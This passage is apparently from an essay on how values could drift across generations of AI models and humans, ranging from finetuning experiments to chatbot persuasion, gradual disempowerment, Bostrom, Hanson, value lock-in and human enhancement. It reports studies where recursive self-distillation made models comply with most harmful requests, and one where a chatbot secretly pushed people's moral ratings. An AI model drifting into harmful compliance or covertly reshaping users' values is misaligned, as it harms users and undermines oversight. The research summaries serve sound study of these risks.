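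Other traits behave similarly. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, hopelessness or contempt for humans, and trained each generation on the output of the last. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) The traits mostly persisted or faded. When the models passed on their traits by writing documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified them, and the writing usually became less coherent as the trait grew stronger.

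Amplification was reliable only when a single model kept learning, round after round, to prefer its own latest answers to those of the original model. It mostly stopped when the researchers restarted from the original model each round. Restarting this way is a simple precaution for developers, though a company may not want to take it if it hopes its models will keep learning from experience.

The most worrying result comes from Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They took two safe models and 20 harmful requests that both models refused or answered safely. They added a harmless remark, such as "Excellent", to each request and trained each model to respond to the request alone as it had responded to the request with the remark. Each updated model then served as the teacher for the next round. At the start,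 the models were learning only from their own safe answers. Yet on 440 other harmful requests, one model's compliance rate rose from 31% to 97%, and the other's rose from 26% to 94%.

Randomly chosen harmless requests did not have this effect, but the researchers found specific harmless requests that did. The researchers used no malicious teacher and no bad examples, so a developer who checked the first round of training data would have found nothing wrong.

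Where a line of models ends up may depend mainly on who does the selecting. *Value dynamics*, a small project published on the forum LessWrong, analyses this with the breeder's equation, which also underlies the formula for choosing embryos. A model writes six answers to each question, a judge keeps two, and the model trains on those. The expected difference between the answers kept and all the answers written is

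difference = spread × agreement,

where spread is how much the answers vary in the value being measured, and agreement is the correlation between that value and the judge's preferences. If a taste for gambling has a spread of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agreement is 0.5, the kept answers will be about 0.15 more inclined to gamble. The model then moves roughly to where the kept answers are.

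Measurements from the first round predicted a run's final value with an average error of 0.12 on that scale, compared with 0.43 for a forecast of no change. In one run, the model had come to choose the risky option almost every time. Introducing a judge that always favoured the safest answer reversed the drift. This shows how much influence the judge has, though it was a single experiment and all the models were small.

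### A toy calculation

Suppose that a value fades at the rate already imagined for people's ability to disagree, 1% a generation, and that nothing makes up the loss. After 50 generations the share left is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61,

or about 61%. If a human generation lasts 25 years, 50 of them take 1,250 years, roughly the time since Charlemagne. If a company replaces its model every six months, 50 generations take 25 years. A line of AI systems could therefore drift as far within one person's career as a human society would drift between the early Middle Ages and now, even if each step were equally small.

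Several of the assumptions are wrong in practice. For example, the rate of loss may not be constant. In the owl experiment, the trace in the models' internal activity faded by about 4.5% per generation at first. At that rate, a tenth of the trace would remain after 50 generations. But the fading slowed, and the curve Vo and colleagues fitted implies that about 65% of the first student's trace would remain.

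The changes need not all go in the same direction either. If each generation moved a value by 1% at random, up or down, the steps would partly cancel, and the typical net change after 50 generations would be about √50, or 7%, instead of 39%. A grader with a consistent slant makes the steps add up again, as the gambling models showed. A model also has more than one ancestor, because it learns from human writing and from the output of other companies' models. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Others' Outputs?* (Vu et al., 2026) found that such mixing can introduce a model to concepts it had missed but also make models perform more alike.

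The least realistic assumption is that nobody corrects the loss. Suppose developers compare each new model with the original standard and restore a tenth of whatever is missing. If *v* is the share of the value that a generation has, the next generation has

0.99*v* + 0.1 × (1 − 0.99*v*).

The share preserved settles at about 92%, however many generations follow. Fairly weak correction is enough to stop the drift, provided that developers compare each model with the original standard. If they compare it only with its predecessor and restore a tenth of that generation's loss, each step keeps 99.1% instead of 99%. After 50 generations 64% is left, hardly more than with no correction.

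Companies do test their models before releasing them, but the results so far are mixed. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares successive releases from four model families. The overall success rate of attempts to get harmful answers rose by 8% for the GPT models and 10% for Claude, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Claude remained the safest family despite the increase. These figures measure how models behave under attack, not what they value. Still, they don't appear to show a consistent trend, or a standard that every new release meets.

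Correction also becomes harder when models learn from one another. In theory, people can keep a single model close to their preferences by selecting its best outputs for the next round of training. But *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) identifies conditions under which this selection makes alignment worse in the long run, because its effects on one model pass to others and back again. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model's owner and its users both select outputs, and proves that no selection rule of the type it considers can at once preserve diversity, give the two sides equal influence and make the outcome independent of where the model started. Whoever designs the correction has to give up at least one of these, and so exercises some of the power Lewis worried about.

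### What chatbots do to moral judgements

The second route leaves people in charge of the world but changes what they care about. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether a chatbot can do this. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they bring about. The other argued from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on everyone's well-being. First, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them a third time without a chatbot.

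A statistical method separated each person's leaning towards rules from their leaning towards good consequences. The table gives the differences between the two groups, measured in standard deviations.

| | Straight after the discussions | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaning towards rules | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Leaning towards consequences | 0.98 | 0.73 |

A difference of 0.53 means the average person who had talked to the rule-based chatbot was more inclined towards rules than about 70% of those who had talked to the other chatbot. These are large effects for a single round of conversations. Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other leaning roughly unchanged. In a second experiment, the shifts carried over to people's opinions on social and political policies.

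In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating, and others with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the persuasion.

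One weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, even if nobody has argued with them. The comparison cases initially averaged 5.4, so rises and falls among them could have cancelled out and hidden this tendency. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled it out as an explanation for their results, but a larger study that pushed some people away from the middle would be more convincing.

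AI can also influence people who never talk to it, by changing how others come across. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 2,939 people to write paragraphs about politics with and without AI help. More than 11,000 readers judged the writers by these paragraphs, without knowing which were AI-assisted. Writers seemed more opinionated, competent and positive with AI help. They objected to many of these distortions, but preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about them.

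This doesn't show that anyone's values changed. But people learn what is normal partly by reading one another, and a teenager who reads thousands of such paragraphs may conclude that everybody else is surer of their opinions than they are. Writers may be affected too. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study based on 19 interviews, cites earlier experiments in which a slanted writing assistant shifted what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

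### Are these changes in values?

A change of values should appear in new situations, hold up against counterarguments and affect choices that require the person to give something up. By that standard, the experiments show less than their titles imply. Lyu's participants gave their final verdicts on the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so some may have just remembered their earlier conclusions. The effect on policy opinions is better evidence because it involved new questions, but people can hold an opinion about a policy without giving anything up.

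The participants in Hong Kong changed their minds about how immoral an act was, but not reliably about how severely to punish it. A participant who came to think less badly of the manager but would still have punished him just as much may have changed how they used a nine-point scale more than what they cared about. Neither study compared the chatbot with a human persuader, and a good philosophy teacher might have had the same effect.

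Similar doubts apply to the models. An owl "preference" is a tendency to produce the word "owl" when asked about animals, and it vanished when Vo and colleagues removed one line of instructions. GPT-4o's violent answers after training on insecure code didn't show that it would act violently if it had the means. Still, researchers can look inside a model for traces that don't appear in its answers, and they have no comparable way to examine a person. They have shown that the answers of both people and models can shift in a consistent direction, and that some of the shift can last.

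Even shifts of this size could move a whole population if almost everyone consulted models with the same slant. Lyu's two chatbots pulled people in opposite directions, so a society split evenly between them might become more divided without changing on average. A single company's embryo index could also move a whole population, but a couple chooses an embryo once or twice in their lives, while people may consult a chatbot several times a day.

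### Losing influence a little at a time

Besides persuading people, AI could change what a society passes on by replacing them in its institutions. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power or any single great advance in AI capabilities. On their account, these institutions have served human interests partly because they needed people. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, so it has to keep them reasonably content. A company needs workers and customers, and a song spreads only if people enjoy singing it. As AI systems take over more of these roles, the institutions have less need to serve human interests.

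Nobody has to intend for AI to change the values that are passed on. A firm that keeps its human managers may lose business to one that replaces them with faster, cheaper AI, and a government that lets AI draft its regulations may get better regulations. Each decision can be sensible, and people might not object to any of them until they no longer had much say.

The argument bears most directly on constitutive risk when it is applied to culture. Until now, stories and moral rules have had to pass through human minds to reach the next generation, and people have dropped the ones they found boring or cruel. If AI systems write most stories and other AI systems decide who sees them, people will have less influence over what is passed on. Children might grow up on whatever stories kept them watching. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in an existential catastrophe, but a milder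 version, in which people lived comfortably with values that no human had shaped, would still be a constitutive change.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues' and Kasirzadeh's accumulative one, take for granted that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people steadily lose power. That assumption needs defending, because making advanced chips requires stable trade, reliable electricity and skilled staff, and failing institutions might provide none of them. This is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh, whose scenario ends in collapse, than for Kulveit and colleagues, who describe institutions that could keep working extremely well but no longer serve people.

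Another doubt is whether institutions look after people mainly because they need them. Many states support pensioners who will never work or fight again. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote and have children who pay taxes, and that nobody has yet seen how a state would treat its citizens if it needed none of them. Some oil-rich states can fund themselves with little help from taxpayers, but they provide only limited evidence, and it is mixed. Norway is a democracy with generous public services, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and several of the others are dictatorships.

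### When AI does what people want

Even if none of this happens, and very capable AI systems faithfully do what people want, values could still change beyond recognition, because AI could help people change what they want. Drugs that reduce appetite already let people weaken one of their own desires. Much better genetics, brain science and persuasion might let them do the same with jealousy, ambition or indifference to strangers.

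A society might have good reason to start by removing the traits that make a few people cruel, and almost everyone would be glad. Its AI systems would then serve the wishes of the slightly altered population, which might want a further change that the original population would have found odd. A majority could support every step after careful thought, even though the original population would reject the final result. AI systems that both shape people's wishes and serve them can always satisfy those people, but their satisfaction doesn't show whether they should have those wishes.

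Cultures have always changed, but inherited needs have limited how much. Hunger, parents' attachment to their children and the wish for other people's approval have persisted through all of these changes. If people could edit these needs too, it is unclear what would keep later generations even roughly like their ancestors. In the toy calculation, this would remove the original standard used for correction.

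One objection is that people don't give up what they care about most. A woman who takes an appetite drug does so because she wants to be healthy. She wouldn't take a drug that stopped her loving her children, however pleasant it was, because she can see now that they would suffer. If people change only the desires that get in the way of deeper ones, change should slow once they have dealt with the worst conflicts.

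This may be right, but it assumes that people can tell which of their desires are deepest, and many have never tried. Some also want their deepest desires to change. A religious convert may pray to want different things, and a selfish man may wish he cared more about others for their own sake. Nobody has evidence about whether people with the power to rewrite themselves would stop after fixing a few flaws.

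An AI system clever enough to redesign human desires would presumably see where the process was heading and warn people. It is harder to say whose wishes should decide what happens after the warning. If the system serves whoever is alive at the time, it will help each generation take the next step, provided they have listened to the warning and still want to. If it serves the generation that built it, it will refuse, and the result will be value lock-in, where that generation's values, including its mistakes, bind everyone who comes later.

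A compromise would be to protect only a few things, such as people's ability to understand a proposed change, argue about it and turn it down. Later generations would have good reason to endorse that protection, and it would rule out breeding people to be obedient or persuading them to become so. But like the narrow reading of Jonas's rule, it would not stop people from calmly deciding to give up grief or music.

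## Is deliberate change riskier than leaving change to evolution and culture?

Humanity would change even if nobody designed its descendants. If musical people happened to have fewer children for long enough, later generations could have no ear for music without anyone having selected an embryo. Yet people who object to edited children or AI successors usually compare them with people as they are now.

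A planned change should be compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose somebody values humanity as it is today at 100 points and expects a planned change to lower that to 60. If unplanned change over the same period would lower it to 70, the plan makes the outcome 10 points worse, not 40. If unplanned change would lower it to 40, the plan makes the outcome 20 points better. The same problem applies to Cohen's bias towards keeping existing things, because humanity may not stay as it is if left alone.

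People have so far stayed fairly similar in some ways, both across cultures and over time. Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, lists habits found in cultures worldwide, including jokes, gossip, hospitality, mourning and music. People now watch stories on television instead of hearing them round a campfire, but they still want stories. Sotala thinks this similarity comes from constraints, such as having separate minds and being unable to edit our desires. If technology removes those constraints, the past is a poor guide to what undirected change would do next.

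### Bostrom's case against trusting evolution

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the optimist Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, evolution has led from simple cells to conscious minds, and culture has brought longer lives and more knowledge, so both will probably continue to have good results.

His first objection is that observers could only have seen a record of success. Suppose life dies out early on 99.9% of the planets where it begins. Anyone who wonders about the matter must live on one of the other 0.1%, and will look back on an unbroken record of success. People in a universe where life nearly always flourishes would look back on the same record, so it isn't evidence for either possibility.

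This seems right about the rise of intelligence, although some philosophers disagree because they treat their own existence as evidence for a universe with many observers. It applies much less to recent history. People could exist and ask about progress even if nobody had abolished slavery or eradicated smallpox, so an optimist can still cite the last few centuries.

Bostrom's other objection applies to those centuries too, because a good trend can end. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. That depends on people wanting fewer children than they could have, and on children taking many years to grow up. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks, but few men want that. Given time, genes or culture could spread a stronger desire for children. The Hutterites, a religious group who oppose birth control, average nine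 children per woman.

Uploads would remove the other limit, since they could copy themselves almost instantly and their numbers might double in days. No economy could grow that fast, so incomes would fall until most uploads could barely afford to run. The leisure that people now spend on friends and music may therefore last for only a short period of history.

### What competition might remove

Bostrom gives two examples of where such competition could lead. In *Mindless Outsourcers*, uploads save effort by hiring specialised modules, first for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for decisions about their own lives. More efficient rivals displace those who keep doing these things themselves. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In *All-Work-And-No-Fun*, the workers are still conscious, but humour, love and dancing have disappeared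 because drudgery is more profitable.

A small advantage would be enough for the hobbyists' rivals to outnumber them. Suppose the hobbyists start as 99% of the population and their rivals multiply 2% faster in each generation. The two groups are equal in size after about 232 generations, and the hobbyists are down to 1% after 464. Reaching equal size takes 5,800 years at 25 years a generation, but only four and a half years if uploads produce a new generation every week.

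The hobbyists might keep their property and their numbers, and shrink only as a share of the population. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the others would be using up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. This argument, like his view of permanent stagnation, will persuade only people who think possible future lives matter a great deal.

It is less clear that competition would remove consciousness or joy. Sotala supports the idea with a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman, who put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. After 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because shorter strands copied themselves faster. But the RNA only had to copy itself, while workers in an economy also have to solve problems.

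In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) imagines "locusts", agents who want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Even they would have to build spaceships and deal with rivals, so they would probably need to be very intelligent. If consciousness comes with any mind that can reflect on itself, competition couldn't remove it without making the locusts stupid. He considers this an open question, and is less hopeful that pleasure or kindness to the weak would survive competition.

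Joyful activities might also survive because they advertise ability. A peacock's tail signals health because only a healthy bird can maintain one, and wit or dancing may show off a human mind in a similar way. Bostrom doubts that uploads would need such displays, since they might not reproduce sexually and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. Any displays that did survive might have no value in themselves.

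Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for ruling out either scenario, not that either is likely. That is enough to show that a constitutive change could happen without anyone designing it, and that leaving things alone is not automatically the cautious choice.

### Does controlling evolution take a singleton?

Bostrom thinks that if competition is leading to a terrible outcome, trying to stop ruthlessly efficient minds from arising would fail. Uploads could check every copy for errors, but new traits also come from learning and from combining old abilities in new ways. Some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Preventing every such case might require a society that allowed no experiments.

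He prefers to change the economic incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise the hobbyists so that conscious, playful minds could still support themselves. A free market might not protect these minds, even if everybody wanted them to still exist in a million years, because each person could leave the expense to somebody else.

Bostrom argues that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could keep such a policy going, because it would have no outside competitors. If one country taxed outsourcing and its neighbour didn't, the neighbour would grow faster, and the first country would eventually have to drop the tax or lose its influence.

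In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi identifies three possible ways to keep competition from deciding humanity's future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, and a defensive advantage so great that a group can ignore its rivals. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, coordinated on a small scale in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, with no outside authority to enforce the rules. The Andaman Islanders may have had a defensive advantage of this kind. Some of them could keep hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

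World government and coordination are really forms of Bostrom's proposal, because he uses "singleton" broadly enough to include a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced. Defensive advantage is a real alternative, because if every community could easily protect itself, each could live as it liked and no one would need to control the whole. Nobody knows whether future technology will favour defence. Carlsmith says people often tell him very confidently that it will in space, but he doesn't share their confidence.

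He also discusses a reason good values might need less protection than Bostrom supposes. People who care about joy could work as ruthlessly as anyone else now and enjoy the results later. If this *strategy-stealing assumption* holds, caring about joy is no handicap. It may fail against locusts, which might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Nobody could bargain with them to stop, because they want to burn things up. It may also fail for people who refuse to lie, or who have frail human bodies to protect. Still, banning the creation of locusts would be a much smaller task than managing all of evolution.

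Assadi uses the three ways out to estimate the chance of an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. If such a future is inevitable without at least one of them, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage),

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier ways out have failed. Somebody who gives each a 50% chance of failing should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more, provided humanity doesn't go extinct first. To get below 1%, she would have to think each way out about 79% likely to succeed.

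These numbers are a reason to take the problem seriously, but not to build a singleton now. Bostrom himself warns that a singleton could become a permanent, global, oppressive regime. If that regime began next century, it might be worse than an unplanned constitutive change that takes thousands of years.

### Hanson on our strange descendants

Robin Hanson, an economist who used to work in AI research, also rejects the assumption that our descendants would otherwise stay like us, but he is much more relaxed about the prospect of their changing. He argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that human culture is very flexible, that it has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fifty-fold within the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, a decade would bring as much cultural change as five centuries would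 now. Our descendants would then have values very unlike ours even if nobody built AI, and we might live long enough to be at their mercy.

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson calls future AIs "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes our behaviour and that of our descendants, which for humans is now mostly culture. If people teach AIs to value laughter, law and friendship, and those AIs teach their successors, then AIs will pass on our genes in this sense. He compares stopping them to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case people in space one day outnumber those who stayed. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he attributes the fear of AIs to people's partiality to their own side against rivals, which they mistakenly extend to descendants who don't exist yet.

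Hanson also argues that natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants, however strange they are. That is a weak reason to welcome strange descendants. Bostrom points out that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but the outcome would not be good. Hanson's main claim does not depend on this argument, because values could change greatly whether or not selection favours the change.

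In a related argument, the researcher Ben Garfinkel writes in a forum post that no generation has ever had much of the control over humanity's future that people worry AI will make us lose. Ten thousand years ago, nobody decided that farming should replace foraging, or that states and widespread slavery should follow. Farming could spread without such a decision because, as Assadi explains, farmers got more food from the same land, so they outnumbered foragers and took their territory, even though early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease.

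Garfinkel is right about the past, but as one reply to his post points out, people can lose an opportunity they have never used. He had already included missing a chance to take control among the worries he thought clearer. He also separates whether the future will be worse from whether we will have less freedom to choose it. Even if nobody chooses AI's effects, just as nobody chose farming's, AI could still turn out much worse.

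### Is this change different from earlier ones?

One reply to Hanson is that speed matters. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a debate in which Hanson says that the economy doubled every 250,000 years in the Stone Age and now doubles about every 15 years. He doesn't expect change to outrun our ability to adapt. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz asks who "we" are, and Hanson answers that he means whoever dominates the economy. That answer offers people little reassurance if AIs dominate the economy, because AIs might adapt to changes that people could not.

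Another reply is that future minds could differ from us much more than any human society has, because they may lack the inherited needs that all cultures share. Mowshowitz says he would be mostly content with a galaxy full of people who held the values of China in 2000 BC, and he thinks this has to do with how biological humans work. Garfinkel agrees that our biology creates strong biases towards certain values, and AI systems need not share those biases.

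Hanson answers that biology has allowed more variety than we notice. Many ancient people would be appalled that we neglect their gods, talk back to our elders and put romance before duty to the family. He also expects early AIs to resemble us, because companies will build them for jobs that humans used to do. Carlsmith replies that an AI could fit into the human economy without having human values. This worry gets some support from the experiments in which models picked up traits that nobody could see in their training data.

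The argument from biology is therefore strongest against AI successors. It applies to genetic design only if parents or governments change the needs that humans share. Children designed to have a lower risk of heart disease, for example, would still get hungry and want their parents.

Hanson's harder question is what has to survive. One can accept losing a particular song if people still like hip-hop, losing hip-hop if they still like music, and perhaps losing music if they enjoy something else that takes skill and expresses feeling. He sees no principle for deciding where to stop. In Lantz's account, the AI researcher Katja Grace replies that she may not know exactly what she cares about, but she knows that a world where nothing happens except a number in a ledger getting bigger would not contain it.

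The last difference, drawn by Habermas, is between persuading people, who can respond, and designing them. The ancient Greeks show why it matters. We are glad they didn't make us more Greek, but, as Jonas saw, people's approval of how they were made proves little. Carlsmith asks instead whether the Greeks themselves would be glad on reflection. If we could convince Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he would agree he was lucky not to have controlled our values.

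Hanson doubts that reasons did much to change people's values. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says that changes in values usually follow a fight between factions, after which the winners explain why everyone should be pleased. If so, much unplanned change, such as foragers losing their land without being persuaded to give it up, was no more respectful than design would be.

But as Carlsmith points out, this doesn't support Hanson's relaxed conclusion. If ordinary drift will produce people whose values would horrify us even after careful reflection, that is a reason to guide ordinary drift as well, not to stop worrying about AI. Guiding drift doesn't justify brainwashing anybody, since influencing which people come to exist differs from altering people who already exist.

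Deliberate change is not riskier just because it is deliberate. Planners can aim at something good and check whether they have achieved it, which evolution cannot do. Deliberate change is dangerous when it affects nearly everyone at once, happens faster than anyone can judge the results, or cannot be reversed. Unplanned change is dangerous under the same conditions, but so far it has usually been slower and has taken different directions in different places.

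### Drift or lock-in

If drift is dangerous, one response is to stop it. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost all human work, would make this technically possible. AGI could preserve a detailed set of values exactly and run institutions that pursued them for millions or even trillions of years. Values have changed in the past partly because children don't simply inherit their parents' views. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, notes that designers could choose the preferences of AI systems, and perhaps of human children, which would remove that source of change.

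Lock-in would also preserve errors. If Aristotle's generation had fixed its values permanently, people would still own slaves. Suppose we are 90% sure of each of ten important moral beliefs, and that our mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so fixing the whole list would probably make at least one mistake permanent. Carlsmith compares the people who would enforce such a regime to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

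Permitting every change has the opposite problem, because we would have no say in what came next, even if it were a world of unconscious workers that almost everyone now alive would reject. Permitting every change might not keep the future open either. Assadi points out that if technology eventually stops advancing, one set of practices might remain the most competitive indefinitely. Drift could then lock in values that no one had chosen.

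### Courses in between

**Slow change** would give people time to notice mistakes. But it would delay cures as well as disasters, and some people would die waiting. Hanson doubts that delay would make much difference in the long run. He says engineers in 1960 probably wouldn't have learned much by thinking about computers for twenty years before building more of them. As with Bostrom's tax, a rival could also refuse to take part. And a 1% loss in each generation would still add up, even if each generation considered it carefully.

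**Reversibility** would let people try a change without committing their successors to it. Bostrom suggests *safety pacts*. Before altering herself, a person would authorise somebody she trusts to undo the alteration if it changed her in a way she would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could appoint a copy of herself. Assadi notes that engineers might similarly reset an AI system whose goals had drifted. But a safety pact gives the earlier self a veto over the later one. A woman who had become more generous might beg her guardian not to turn her back, and the guardian would have to decide which self to obey. Resetting an AI system might seriously harm it if it were a person. Resetting a whole population would also be much harder, because children who had grown up with the change would have no earlier state to return to.

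**Several kinds of successor** could exist side by side, with some people staying much as they are while others become uploads or edit their children. A mistake would then affect only one group, and the groups could learn from one another. Bostrom would allow even unconscious agents, which might be very useful, as long as they didn't take over the territory that conscious agents depend on. But someone would have to guard the borders and decide which kinds are too dangerous to permit. That would require much of the power that variety is meant to avoid. The unaltered group might also end up as little more than the token number of humans that Shiller was willing to keep.

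**Fixing a procedure instead of an outcome** is closest to what MacAskill favours. He calls his goal "viatopia", a condition from which society can steer itself towards something truly good. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* reports that he compares it to the convention that wrote the United States Constitution, which fixed a way of making decisions and left room for experiment. But the convention also barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and enslaved people had no vote. Later Americans could amend the document, but they abolished slavery only after a civil war. Anyone who designs such a procedure has to decide who takes part, including whether uploads, AI systems or edited people count, and those decisions already favour some values over others.

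## Should humanity accept being changed to avoid extinction?

Slow change, reversible change and a good decision procedure all take time, and they help only if humanity survives long enough to benefit. Some writers think humanity may not survive unless people change first. If they are right, refusing a constitutive risk could leave humanity facing a larger existential risk.

### Making people better

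Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that human moral psychology is unsuited to the power people now have. For most of our history people lived in small groups and could affect only their immediate surroundings, so we evolved to care mainly about our own group. Now a few states could destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect that within this century perhaps millions of people will be able to do as much damage with engineered germs, nanotechnology or AI. They think education is probably not enough, so they want researchers to look for genetic or other biological ways of making people more altruistic and just. Jonas also thought an ethics of neighbours no longer suited our powers, but he wanted to change the ethics rather than alter people.

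Their argument relies on the claim that harming is easier than benefiting. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. The World Health Organization took ten years to eradicate smallpox, but somebody who released a modified strain in every major airport could cause a global epidemic much faster. They call the worst case Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible for ever. No equally large benefit exists, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue for ever.

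If they are right, a few exceptional people matter more than the average. Suppose a million people could cause Ultimate Harm, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year. The chance of catastrophe that year would be about 63%. If moral enhancement halved each person's chance, the risk would still be about 39%, and lowering it to 1% would require reducing each person's chance a hundredfold. People inclined to mass murder are also unlikely to volunteer for treatment. A voluntary programme might therefore make people kinder on average without greatly reducing the risk of catastrophe.

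In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, John Harris reads Persson and Savulescu as wanting to make moral enhancement mandatory and to put cognitive enhancement on hold until moral enhancement is ready. They deny wanting the delay. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, point out that it would also hold back moral enhancement, since somebody has to discover how to do it. Persson and Savulescu agree that they need the science, and would use cognitive enhancement to speed it up.

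Harris also objects that freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. Persson and Savulescu reply that if people can be free even when causes fully determine their actions, an enhanced person who reliably does what she thinks right is as free as someone naturally virtuous. They add that if freedom requires that nothing fully determines our actions, no treatment can fully determine them either. This second argument shows that some freedom would remain, but the treatment could still reduce it.

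It is unclear how much Persson and Savulescu's proposal would change what humanity is. They want people to act for the same reasons as the most moral people alive today. They suggest making men more like women in empathy and aggression, or more like the men who already resemble women in these respects. They accept that family ties might weaken, but only where those ties lead to nepotism. No one knows whether a treatment could reduce nepotism without reducing a parent's devotion. Persson and Savulescu also admit that finding the techniques will take time, "quite possibly too much time".

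### Making people cleverer

A newer proposal is to raise human intelligence. Its backers expect AI far more capable than people to kill everyone unless somebody first solves the alignment problem, which is how to give such AI goals that are safe for humanity. The Manifund funding request *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses* says this is probably far too hard for the people now alive. It proposes delaying such AI while helping parents have much cleverer children, who might solve the problem.

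One of the main advocates is Benson-Tilsen, who founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024 to make the case for editing embryos. Mother Jones (2026) reports that billionaires who financed the AI boom are also funding the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, also supports raising human intelligence. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, part of the online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists papers on how to do it. Benson-Tilsen has in mind gains of 30 to 50 IQ points. Choosing among ten embryos gives only a few points, so the plan depends on methods that nobody can use yet, such as making eggs from stem cells and selecting or editing repeatedly in the laboratory.

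Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2025), applies Bostrom's reversal test to human intelligence amplification (HIA) in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He argues that hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and that it would be a coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so raising it would probably help. He admits that this isn't a proof, and in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he gives a counterargument, that the present level may be the safest because laws and customs have adapted to people as they are.

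His better argument is that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. Anybody with a knife can cut a patient open, but making her better takes a great deal of knowledge. With very powerful AI, people may get only one attempt. Persson and Savulescu start from almost the same asymmetry and draw nearly the opposite lesson, that cleverness is dangerous without better morals. Both conclusions could be true, because intelligence helps both people trying to make AI safe and people recklessly building it, and it matters which group it helps more.

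In the second post, Benson-Tilsen lists reasons to fear that greater human intelligence would help the reckless more, though he doesn't accept all of them. AI research has many experiments that people can run in parallel, so even moderately clever recruits speed it up. Alignment research has few useful experiments, and each idea depends on earlier ones. AI companies also pay well. Regulation depends on persuading politicians, which takes time more than brilliance. Greater intelligence without greater wisdom might be like giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. One reader added that millions of people already have IQs above 145, and almost none of them work on the dangers of AI.

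### Would the children grow up in time?

In a 2026 *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen concedes that the plan is "almost totally useless" if artificial general intelligence arrives within 15 years. By this he means a system that could improve itself and would probably take over the world. A commenter on *New cause area*, his post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that an enhanced child born today would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. The technology would have to come first, and Benson-Tilsen thinks $200 million to $1 billion might make it technically possible in five to ten years.

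At the slower end, that makes 35 years. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after 35 years is

0.95³⁵ ≈ 17%.

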